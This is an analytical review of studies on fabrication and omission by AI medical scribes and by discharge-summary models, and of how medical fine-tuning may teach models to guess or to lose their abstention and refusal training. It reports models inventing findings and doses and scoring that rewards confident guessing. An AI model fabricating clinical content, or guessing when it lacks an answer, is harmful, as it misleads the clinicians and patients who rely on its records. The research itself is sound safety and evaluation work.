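The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. A scribe that mistakes a telephone call for an examination may invent several findings in a row. At 1.47% per sentence, 20-sentence notes contain 0.29 fabricated sentences on average. If fabricated sentences always came in pairs, at most about 15% of notes would contain any. The figures from Fox and colleagues also suggest some clustering. If their estimated 265 distinct errors had fallen at random across 565 notes, about 37% of the notes would have contained at least one, but they found errors in 31.3%.

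The 1.47% also averages good designs with bad ones, so it is not the error rate of any one product. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, the 25 notes contained 25 major fabrications, compared with 4 for a simpler prompt. One of their best designs produced 1 major fabrication and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. The team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to measure them, so the best results may not carry over to new consultations. The team also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is weaker than current models.

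*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a much higher error rate per note from a smaller test of two commercial scribes. The researchers turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud while the scribes listened, then checked the draft notes. They found 127 errors, spread across 31 of the 44 notes (70%).

| Study | Notes | Additions, wrong statements or fabrications | Omissions | Notes with at least one error |
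|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 from three commercial scribes | 63% of findings | 23% of findings; in 15.4% of notes | 31.3% |
| Biro | 44 from two commercial scribes | 20 errors, or 0.5 per note | 88 errors, or 2.0 per note | 70% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, mostly from GPT-4 | 191 note sentences, or 0.4 per note | 1,712 transcript sentences, or 3.8 per note | Not reported |

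The residents judged for themselves what counted as an error, which may explain much of the gap between 70% and 31.3%. But differences between reviewers can't explain every difference between scribes. Using the same classification for both products, the same residents found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often included irrelevant text or put text in the wrong place.

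There is less evidence from routine practice. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial of the scribes DAX and Nabla, clinicians rated how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The average ratings were 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, or "occasionally" in the trial's wording. This confirms that such errors reach clinicians in real use, but the ratings depend on what busy users remembered noticing, and omissions are easy to miss.

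In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The audit of three scribes found verified omissions in 15.4% of notes. Both figures are percentages of notes and they are close, but the reviewers and standards differed so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

### What should count as an omission

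A count of omissions depends on what the researcher expects the note to contain. Researchers can check an AI scribe's note against the clinician's note from the same visit, but this can penalize the scribe for leaving out information that was not in the transcript. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided therapists' notes from 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions into 862 separate claims. Five language models then judged whether the transcript supported each claim. By majority vote, they judged 475 claims (55%) unsupported.

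Some claims in the therapists' notes had no support in the transcript but were not necessarily invented. The therapists had watched the patient walk, measured distances and judged how much help the patient needed, often without saying so aloud. Drafts by Qwen3-235B, an open general-purpose model, contained 64% of the claims that the transcript supported and 17% of those it did not. Scoring the drafts against the therapists' notes would count all the missing claims as omissions, although the model could not have known many of them.

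Hossain and colleagues also prompted models to add missing information from the transcript to their drafts. The automated check found support in the transcript for 75% of the added claims, but the therapists had left many such details out of their own notes. A test that treats the therapist's note as complete would wrongly count these details as invented. Rehabilitation is probably an extreme case because so much of it is physical.

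Using the transcript as the answer key avoids these problems, but graders still have to decide where in the note a fact must appear. In a sample of 40 omission candidates that the audit panel had rejected, Fox and colleagues found that the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who checks the allergy list before prescribing may miss an allergy mentioned only in the history. Some other schemes require each fact to be in the right section and would count that allergy as an omission.

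These choices help explain why the share of errors that are omissions varies so much between published studies. Omissions made up 23.1% of verified errors in the audit of three scribes, but between 54% and 86% in the human-reviewed studies that Fox and colleagues compared it with. The low figure is not evidence that newer scribes omit less, because omissions would have been the largest category if the panel had verified omission candidates as readily as fabrication candidates.

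### Do clinicians write more accurate notes?

The audit had no human-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether an AI scribe's draft is worse than the note it replaces. The US Veterans Health Administration made that comparison in a study led by Ashok Reddy and published in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 humans (physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers) wrote notes from audio recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them.

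The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which awards up to five points in each of ten areas, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination. Human notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases and, on average, in all ten areas. The largest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where humans scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). That recording had background noise, according to epocrates. Across all cases, the scribes did worst on thoroughness, scoring 1.23 points below the humans.

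This is good evidence that the scribes' drafts were worse overall, especially when the audio was poor. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because a score out of five does not show how many statements were false. The scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the original PDQI-9, in which pairs of ratings of the same emergency-department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. A gap of more than 23 points is unlikely to be rating noise, but smaller differences are more likely to be.

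The human note-takers may also have had an advantage because they were not running a clinic at the same time. The AI scribes' notes were unedited drafts, so the comparison does not cover the usual case, in which a clinician corrects the draft before signing it.

Studies that count errors in both AI-written and human-written notes show a smaller difference in fabrication. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from a scribe made by Suki AI, where several of the authors worked, with physicians' notes for the same encounters. Fox and colleagues report its results as hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been things they knew or saw that were not in the source, as with the rehabilitation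 therapists.

Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from the same transcripts given to GPT-4. Under the same review, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more fabrications but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Clinicians' notes are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI-written ones, even when clinicians work from a written transcript.

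### Summaries of existing records

Language models also summarise existing records. A discharge summary tells the patient's next clinicians what happened during a hospital stay and what should follow. Its central narrative, the hospital course, may condense dozens of notes and test results. This task doesn't directly involve speech recognition, so errors come from the language model or the records themselves.

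Comparisons with physicians generally find that models leave out more but do not clearly invent more. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, 22 attending physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were human-written. Healthcare Innovation's news report *Researchers* quotes the study's conclusion that the two kinds of summary did not differ in overall quality. The model's summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies but were just as likely as the physicians' to contain hallucinations.

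*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found a similar pattern with newer models. The researchers compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and counted the average number of errors per record:

| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
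| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models made more errors in total, mostly because they omitted more than twice as much. The small differences in fabrication were not statistically significant. These studies count some false statements, such as wrong severity scores, as inaccuracies rather than fabrications, so the lack of a significant increase in fabrications does not rule out an increase in false statements.

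*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared physician-written and model-written summaries of 292 stays at a Dutch academic hospital, using a tool built into the hospital's record system. Eight clinicians who did not know the source rated the model's summaries as less complete, similarly correct and more concise. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries, compared with 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected 3.1% of the model's outright.

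Results from routine use depend on what clinicians notice and report. *MedAgentBrief* describes a Stanford tool that emailed draft hospital courses to 11 physicians over ten weeks in 2025. The physicians used 219 of the 384 drafts, with edits, in final discharge summaries. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They knew the cases well because they were treating the patients, but they were not checking every sentence against the record, so the 2% is probably a minimum.

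In one of the Stanford drafts, an omission made true statements misleading. The summary recorded that a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition (Stanford University, 2026). A reader could easily conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. A physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm.

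Accuracy results were less favourable when NYU Langone Health tested a tool inside Epic, a widely used record system, on 100 hospital admissions. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), ten residents edited drafts by physicians and by the model, and eight hospitalists evaluated the results. The residents changed a smaller share of the model's drafts, but the reviewing physicians found more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. A lightly edited draft is not necessarily more accurate, since the editor may have missed its errors.

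Physicians and models also work from different information, which makes a common standard hard to apply. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) divided physician-written discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the patients' earlier records. Physicians are unlikely to have invented all the rest, so a fact without support in those records is not necessarily a fabrication.

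More likely, many of these facts were new. On the day of discharge, a physician may talk to the patient, change a prescription or arrange a follow-up appointment, and the summary may be the first record of it. Summaries by two language models contained about as many supported facts as the physicians' summaries, but far fewer unsupported ones (3,603 and 4,340). The models had no conversations or decisions of their own to report, so their unsupported facts are harder to explain this way, although the search may have missed some supporting evidence.

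Some omissions come from the source rather than the model. If the physician never recorded a follow-up plan, a model cannot include one without fabricating it, but the patient's next doctor still needs the plan. A better summarising model alone cannot recover the missing decisions, but a hospital can reduce these omissions by having the physician add them.

A larger trial could give a clearer answer. *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* describes a plan to randomly assign 786 hospital discharges to model-assisted or ordinary documentation. Reviewers who do not know which method produced each summary will check it for important omissions and incorrect or invented content. Physicians in the model-assisted group may edit the drafts first, so the trial will test the summaries that patients and later doctors receive.

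### Why these rates do not isolate medical training

Products can perform differently even when their language models were trained the same way. Asgari and colleagues revised the instructions for GPT-4 over four versions without changing the model. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54, while fabrications barely changed, from four to three. An outside auditor of a commercial scribe could not tell whether such a difference came from a new prompt or a new model.

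Biro describes vendors' algorithms as often proprietary, opaque and constantly changing. Federal Practitioner reports that contract terms prevented the researchers in the Veterans Health Administration study from interpreting results for individual vendors. They therefore could not have publicly linked even a large gap between two of the 11 scribes to specific products, or to how those products were trained.

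The study of poisoning records tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but not medically fine-tuned versions of them. It is not publicly known whether the commercial scribes use medically fine-tuned models to write their notes.

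## Why might medical fine-tuning teach a model to fabricate?

Vendors rarely disclose how they trained their models, so the best evidence on how training could cause fabrication comes from experiments in which researchers chose the training data. Most of these experiments used small open models and general facts, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They show how further training can lead a model to fabricate, but direct comparisons are needed to determine whether released medical models fabricate more than their base models.

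### Training on facts the model does not know

Developers often use medical fine-tuning to add knowledge. But a model trained to give answers it could not have produced by itself may also learn to answer other questions without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model that newer ones have long replaced.

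The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked each one 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and the randomness of the output, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets.

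The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and the more of them the training set contained, the lower its accuracy was. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

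A simple regression describes the pattern well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the training set is unknown to the model, learning all of it lowers accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5), close to the measured fall for such a set, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The penalty was smaller, 3.0 instead of 8.3, but still present on kinds of question that the training set did not include. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without support.

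In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but explained it differently. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss.

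To find the cause, they taught the model the countries of invented places, some with plausible names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about plausible names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about identifiers lowered it by at most 4. This suggests the model wasn't simply learning to guess, because it could not have known either kind of fact beforehand, so both should have done similar damage. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real ones.

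Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar facts already in the model. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, it becomes more likely to put Milan there too. In their mathematical account, training on a new fact with answer a changes the model's score for candidate answer y to an old question by

δ = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The first product measures how far training on the new answer pushes the model towards y, where ū is the average over the answers it would otherwise have given. The second product measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two subjects, Bergadena and Milan. For a random identifier this similarity is low, so the model retains the old fact.

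Interference could be a particular problem in medicine, where many drug names share a stem, as lisinopril and ramipril do, but this is an inference because neither team tested medical facts. Interference would make a model wrong about drugs it used to know, while a habit of guessing would also make it answer confidently about drugs it has never encountered. The experiments with invented places are good evidence for interference, but they measured only the loss of known facts, so they do not rule out that models also learn to guess.

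Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning gives a model new knowledge it can use. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. They then gave the model a series of tests on 39 function names from the library, dropping each name once the model failed a test on it.

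Sixteen of the names, such as "test_cache", were uncommon and gave little clue to what the functions did. The model could describe only three of these functions, and it never produced the right name when given a task that called for one of the three. The study reports this as 0% retrieval, based on only three names. The other 23 names, such as "cancel_job", were largely self-explanatory. The model described 20 of these functions and retrieved nine, but picked out only one from a list of similar alternatives. It probably inferred what the functions did from their names.

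The same model answered about 80% of ordinary test questions correctly, because they closely resembled the training questions. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the model had learned the material. In medicine, the equivalent risk would be greatest for drug names that don't reveal what the drug is, such as the brand name Gemzar. But this small study used an old model and software documentation, and a larger model with more training examples could do better.

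How far this applies to medical models depends on how much of their training data is new to them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers used to fine-tune UltraMedical and probably included facts that the smaller Llama 3 model did not know, but no count of them appears to have been published. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, half of the facts were unknown to the model, probably a far larger share than in most real training sets. When they fine-tuned a model on 15,000 ordinary instructions instead, its accuracy on facts ended only 2.6 points lower.

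### Training on notes that their sources do not support

A model that writes notes or summaries can also learn to fabricate from the examples it imitates. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a source document x and a clinician's text y, and adjusts the model to reduce

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This sum is smallest when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the clinician's text, whether or not the source supports that token. If the clinician's summary gives a metformin dose that is missing from the source, training on it makes the model more likely to supply a dose when another source lacks one.

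Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, measured how much unsupported content such examples contain. They paired 100 summaries, written by doctors at a Boston hospital for patients going home, with the section of each patient's record that described the hospital stay. Two final-year medical students found 286 statements in the summaries that this section did not support. Most were probably true and came from elsewhere in the record or from the patient. But a model trained on these pairs is given only that one section, so it cannot distinguish a true dose taken from another document from an invented one.

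The team then removed or replaced the unsupported statements by hand, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned examples, and compared the resulting summaries of 20 other hospital stays. They also gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt, which does not change its parameters.

| Model | Examples | Unsupported statements per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
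| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, prompted | None | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the data reduced Llama's unsupported statements by 40% without making it leave out more information. In one case, the model trained on the original examples told a patient to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in its source. The model trained on cleaned examples gave no dose, but both models wrongly told the patient to continue antibiotics at home.

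This is the most direct evidence that unsupported statements in clinical training data lead to fabrication, but it comes from only 20 test cases, and the two annotators often marked different statements before agreeing on a final list. The team also did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so the results show that the original examples were worse than the cleaned ones, but not whether fine-tuning on either made the model worse than before. GPT-4's totals of 14, 8 and 9 statements differ too little to interpret.

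The usual automatic scores can hide this problem. Hegselmann and colleagues also trained an older summarising model, LED, on tens of thousands of the doctors' summaries. LED scored best on word overlap with the doctors' summaries, ahead of Llama 2 and GPT-4. When the annotators rated how well the summaries kept to their source, GPT-4 did best, and LED did about as badly as the doctors' own summaries. A developer who chose between the models by word overlap would have picked LED, the model that had learned most to go beyond its source.

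Notes of consultations have similar gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the same consultations. The notes came from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, and researchers commonly use them as the correct answers when scoring AI scribes. The model was instructed to accept valid paraphrases, and it classed a discrepancy as material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

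| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 310 | 185 |
| Wrong statement | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 60 | 42 |
| Tentative remark made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. The two collections contained 93 material discrepancies of this kind, about one per note.

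The 100% figure depends on a strict standard and a single model's judgement, and the authors put more weight on the number of discrepancies per note. PriMock57's notes are brief by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. The authors' employer, Composo, also has an interest in showing that the usual reference notes are unreliable. Even so, a clinician's note would have to be far better than this audit suggests to serve as a clean training example.

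The audit did not train a model on these notes, so its relevance to fine-tuning is an inference. A model fine-tuned on similar pairs, where tentative remarks in the transcript become firm diagnoses in the note, would probably learn to make the same change. It would also learn to leave facts out, since missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Both effects would depend on how consistent the pattern was, because a model is more likely to learn a regular change, such as dropping "I think" from every diagnosis, than a one-off error in a dose.

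This mechanism applies mainly to models tuned to write notes and summaries. Many open medical models learned largely from questions and answers, and for them, how answers are scored matters more.

### Exam scores that reward guessing

Most exams give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring teaches models to guess. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for answering is

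p − (1 − p) × c

and the score for "I don't know" is 0. With a 30% chance of being right and no penalty, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the model does better to abstain. In general, answering pays only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). A penalty of one point sets that threshold at 50%, and a penalty of three points sets it at 75%.

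The scoring also affects which model a developer releases. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on them, gets 12 right and scores 72, but also gives 28 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 44, below the abstaining model's 60.

Medical fine-tuning often relies heavily on exam questions. They made up much of the medical text in MedGemma's last training phase, and developers usually advertise medical models by their scores on MedQA. Reinforcement learning on such questions rewards guessing if it gives credit only for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit score, but it could have a similar effect because every exam question in the training set comes with an answer, never "I don't know".

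The argument is mathematically sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it on medical training. Developers also train and select general-purpose models on exams, so a medical model's base model may already guess. Medical training would then increase fabrication only if it rewarded guessing more than the earlier training had. A model might also learn to guess only on questions that look like exams, and still leave a field blank when it writes a note. Other kinds of later training can reduce false statements, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training has reduced some, such as common misconceptions.

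### Overwriting earlier training to abstain

Developers usually train general-purpose models to decline some requests and to admit when they lack an answer. Medical fine-tuning changes the same parameters, so it can weaken that behaviour even if nothing in the medical data encourages fabrication.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on general-knowledge questions, after which it was much more likely to make up an answer to a question that had none. Simple classifiers trained to tell from the original model's internal activity whether a question was answerable still worked on the fine-tuned model. The information had therefore survived, even though the model's answers no longer reflected it. About 60 further training steps on examples of abstention restored much of the model's tendency to abstain. If the model had lost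 the information, recovery would probably have taken longer.

They also fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and then tried to restore its ability to abstain. Their method finds the parameters that matter most for abstaining and least for the medical task, restores their values from before fine-tuning, and makes small adjustments so that they work with the rest. They tested the repaired model on questions about things that do not exist, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model declines most unanswerable questions and few answerable ones. The repair raised F1 from 45.1% to 71.0% and left medical accuracy unchanged. Since restoring the old values helped, fine-tuning had probably overwritten values that helped the model abstain.

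The medical version of this experiment was not very realistic. The fine-tuned model answered only about 10% of its medical test questions correctly, and the questions used to measure abstention were general. The study reports that the method recovered about a third of the lost honesty across all experiments, so the damage was not always easy to undo.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless, and shows that developers can design fine-tuning to preserve that earlier training. Refusing a dangerous request is different from admitting that a record has no vaccination date, and a model could lose one behaviour and keep the other. A hospital therefore cannot assume that either behaviour has survived medical fine-tuning just because the base model had it.

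### Training methods that reduce fabrication

None of these mechanisms makes fabrication inevitable, and more medical text can also help. Kalai and colleagues show that after pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Continued pretraining that repeats rare medical facts could therefore reduce errors about them, although they did not test this.

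The simplest precautions are to stop training early or to remove unknown facts from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues found that both prevented most of the harm, and they report that Meta similarly tuned Llama 3 on examples chosen to match what the model already knew. But removing unknown facts defeats the purpose if a developer wants to teach the model about a new drug.

Another option is to keep the unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set that was half unknown. Their reported percentages work out as follows:

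| Training answers for unknown facts | Training length | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, training the model to abstain cut wrong answers by more than half but also reduced correct answers by about 7 percentage points. On an ordinary exam, the abstaining model would look worse, scoring 36.3% against the other model's 43.0%. If the exam deducted a point for each wrong answer, the abstaining model would score 13.9 and the other −14.0. A developer who wants a model to abstain has to measure this with a test that penalises wrong answers.

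Mixing in facts that the model already knows is less reliable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced fabrication. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing existing knowledge into the new data only partly prevented models from forgetting older facts, and that models began to give confident wrong answers as soon as they started to learn new facts.

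Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities while it learned new facts. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. They also tried updating only the attention layers, which determine how the model combines information from different parts of the text. That protected old facts equally well, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. MedGemma's training also included distillation, but from a larger teacher model rather than an earlier copy of itself, so it may not give the same protection.

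*Baichuan-M3* (2026) provides some evidence from a medical model too. It reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded factual accuracy reduced fabrication. When the developers questioned the model separately about its remaining false claims, 44.9% of the claims matched its answers, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training mainly taught the model to keep to its existing knowledge, and describe the remaining errors as "predominantly *honest errors*". That description goes too far, since 44.9% is less than half, but the result does show that medical training can discourage fabrication if the reward is designed to do so.

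Retrieval avoids some of these problems because developers don't have to train every new fact into the model. But if a model had learned from its training notes to add unsupported details, retrieval would not fully correct this, because the model could add them to retrieved material too.

Medical fine-tuning may also make a model less able to use what it retrieves. *Med-HEAL* (2026) tested whether retrieving examples of past hallucinations and having models criticise their own answers would reduce errors on questions about discharge notes. BioMistral, a medical model built from Mistral 7B Instruct, gained little from the self-criticism. When told to find mistakes, it often produced unrelated biomedical facts instead, which the study attributes partly to its fine-tuning. The study also cites BioMistral's short context window, which long discharge notes could almost fill. BioMistral inherited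 that limit from its base model, so medical training alone cannot explain its poor result.

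## Do medical models fabricate more than the general models they were built from?

Some medical models fabricate more than the general models they were built from. OpenBioLLM-70B was much worse than Llama 3 70B Instruct at recognising when a patient's record did not contain the answer to a question. But several other models fabricated less after medical training. Many published comparisons also use models that differ in size, age and origin as well as training.

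### Questions the record cannot answer

The main text-only comparison is *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2024). It compares nine medical models with general-purpose models, mostly from the same families, on recently published cases and new benchmarks, which the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training.

The LongHealth benchmark uses questions about 20 fictional patient records and has three parts. In the first, the model answers questions about a long record. The second adds unrelated documents to the input. The third tests whether the model reports that the information is missing, as with the date of the tetanus shot in the earlier example, or fabricates an answer.

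| Test | Llama 3 70B Instruct | OpenBioLLM-70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case questions from the journal JAMA | 65.0% | 66.4% | +1.4 |
| Case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 74.6% | 74.1% | −0.5 |
| Logical relation between two clinical statements | 79.4% | 80.9% | +1.5 |
| LongHealth 1: questions about a long record | 81.7% | 80.2% | −1.5 |
| LongHealth 2: unrelated documents added | 77.9% | 75.6% | −2.3 |
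| LongHealth 3: noticing missing information | 91.7% | 62.9% | −28.8 |

The two models were almost equal on the first five tests. On the last, Llama failed about 8% of questions and OpenBioLLM about 37%. Llama also did well when the record contained the answer, so it did not get its high score by calling everything missing. OpenBioLLM had similar medical knowledge and found facts in a long record about as well, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the problem.

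This is strong evidence of a difference between the two models, but slightly weaker evidence about the effect of medical training. OpenBioLLM-70B may have come from base Llama 3 rather than the Instruct version, in which case it never had Meta's instruction training. That training may be why Llama Instruct indicates when information is missing. Dorfner and colleagues also ran LongHealth at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points.

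JSL-MedMNX, a medical version of Mistral 7B, is an exception. It answered only 52.25% of the missing-information questions correctly, but that was more than Mistral 7B Instruct, which Dorfner and colleagues treat as its base model. It did worse than Mistral on the other two parts of LongHealth. Medical training may have made it more likely to call information missing whether or not it was, which would raise its missing-information score and lower the other two. Its developer has not reported the training data, so it is hard to tell what caused the change.

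BioMistral did worse than Mistral on all three parts, but the two models aren't properly matched. *Med-HEAL* identifies BioMistral's base model as version 0.1 of Mistral 7B Instruct, whereas Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2. BioMistral's short context window, a serious handicap with long records, also comes from the older version.

The smaller OpenBioLLM has a similar problem, answering 30.0% of the *New England Journal* questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. OpenBioLLM was built from the version of Llama 3 without Meta's instruction training, which may explain some of the gap.

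The journal version of the study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), concludes that medical models were more likely to hallucinate. The LongHealth results support this for OpenBioLLM-70B and, less clearly, BioMistral, but not for JSL-MedMNX. The results are better evidence about those models than about medical fine-tuning in general.

### Older medical models against newer general ones

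Kim and colleagues found a gap of similar size across more models. In the current version of their paper, they ran seven hallucination tests on seven general-purpose and four medical models. In some tests, the model had to recognise a nonsensical question or notice that none of the listed answers was right. In others, it had to recall details of published research, such as the title of the article with a given PubMed number.

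The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones, a difference of 25.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3). The reported test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general-purpose model with a medical one.

The medical models included MedGemma and older models built on Llama, such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca. The general-purpose group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that is almost certainly much larger. A larger model can probably recall more article titles, with or without medical training. Measuring the effect of medical training would have required comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3, and PMC-LLaMA with the original Llama.

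Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge acquired in large-scale pretraining rather than from narrow optimisation. Their results fit this conclusion, but they would also fit if medical fine-tuning had no effect on fabrication, or even slightly reduced it in models that were much weaker to begin with. The comparison is more useful to a hospital choosing between finished models, which doesn't need to know why one fabricates less.

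A model's age alone can make a large difference to how often it fabricates. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4, two general-purpose models of similar size. Each model wrote 2,989 answers per prompt, given the correct reference text. Depending on the prompt, 6.3% to 6.7% of Gemma 3n's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 2.6% to 3.6% of Gemma 4's. A medical version of Gemma 3n could therefore fabricate about twice as often as Gemma 4 even if the medical training caused none of the difference.

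Age is also a plausible explanation for the results in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which compared three medical models with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Model | Built from | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | Llama 7B | 57.3% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 55.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general-purpose) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% |

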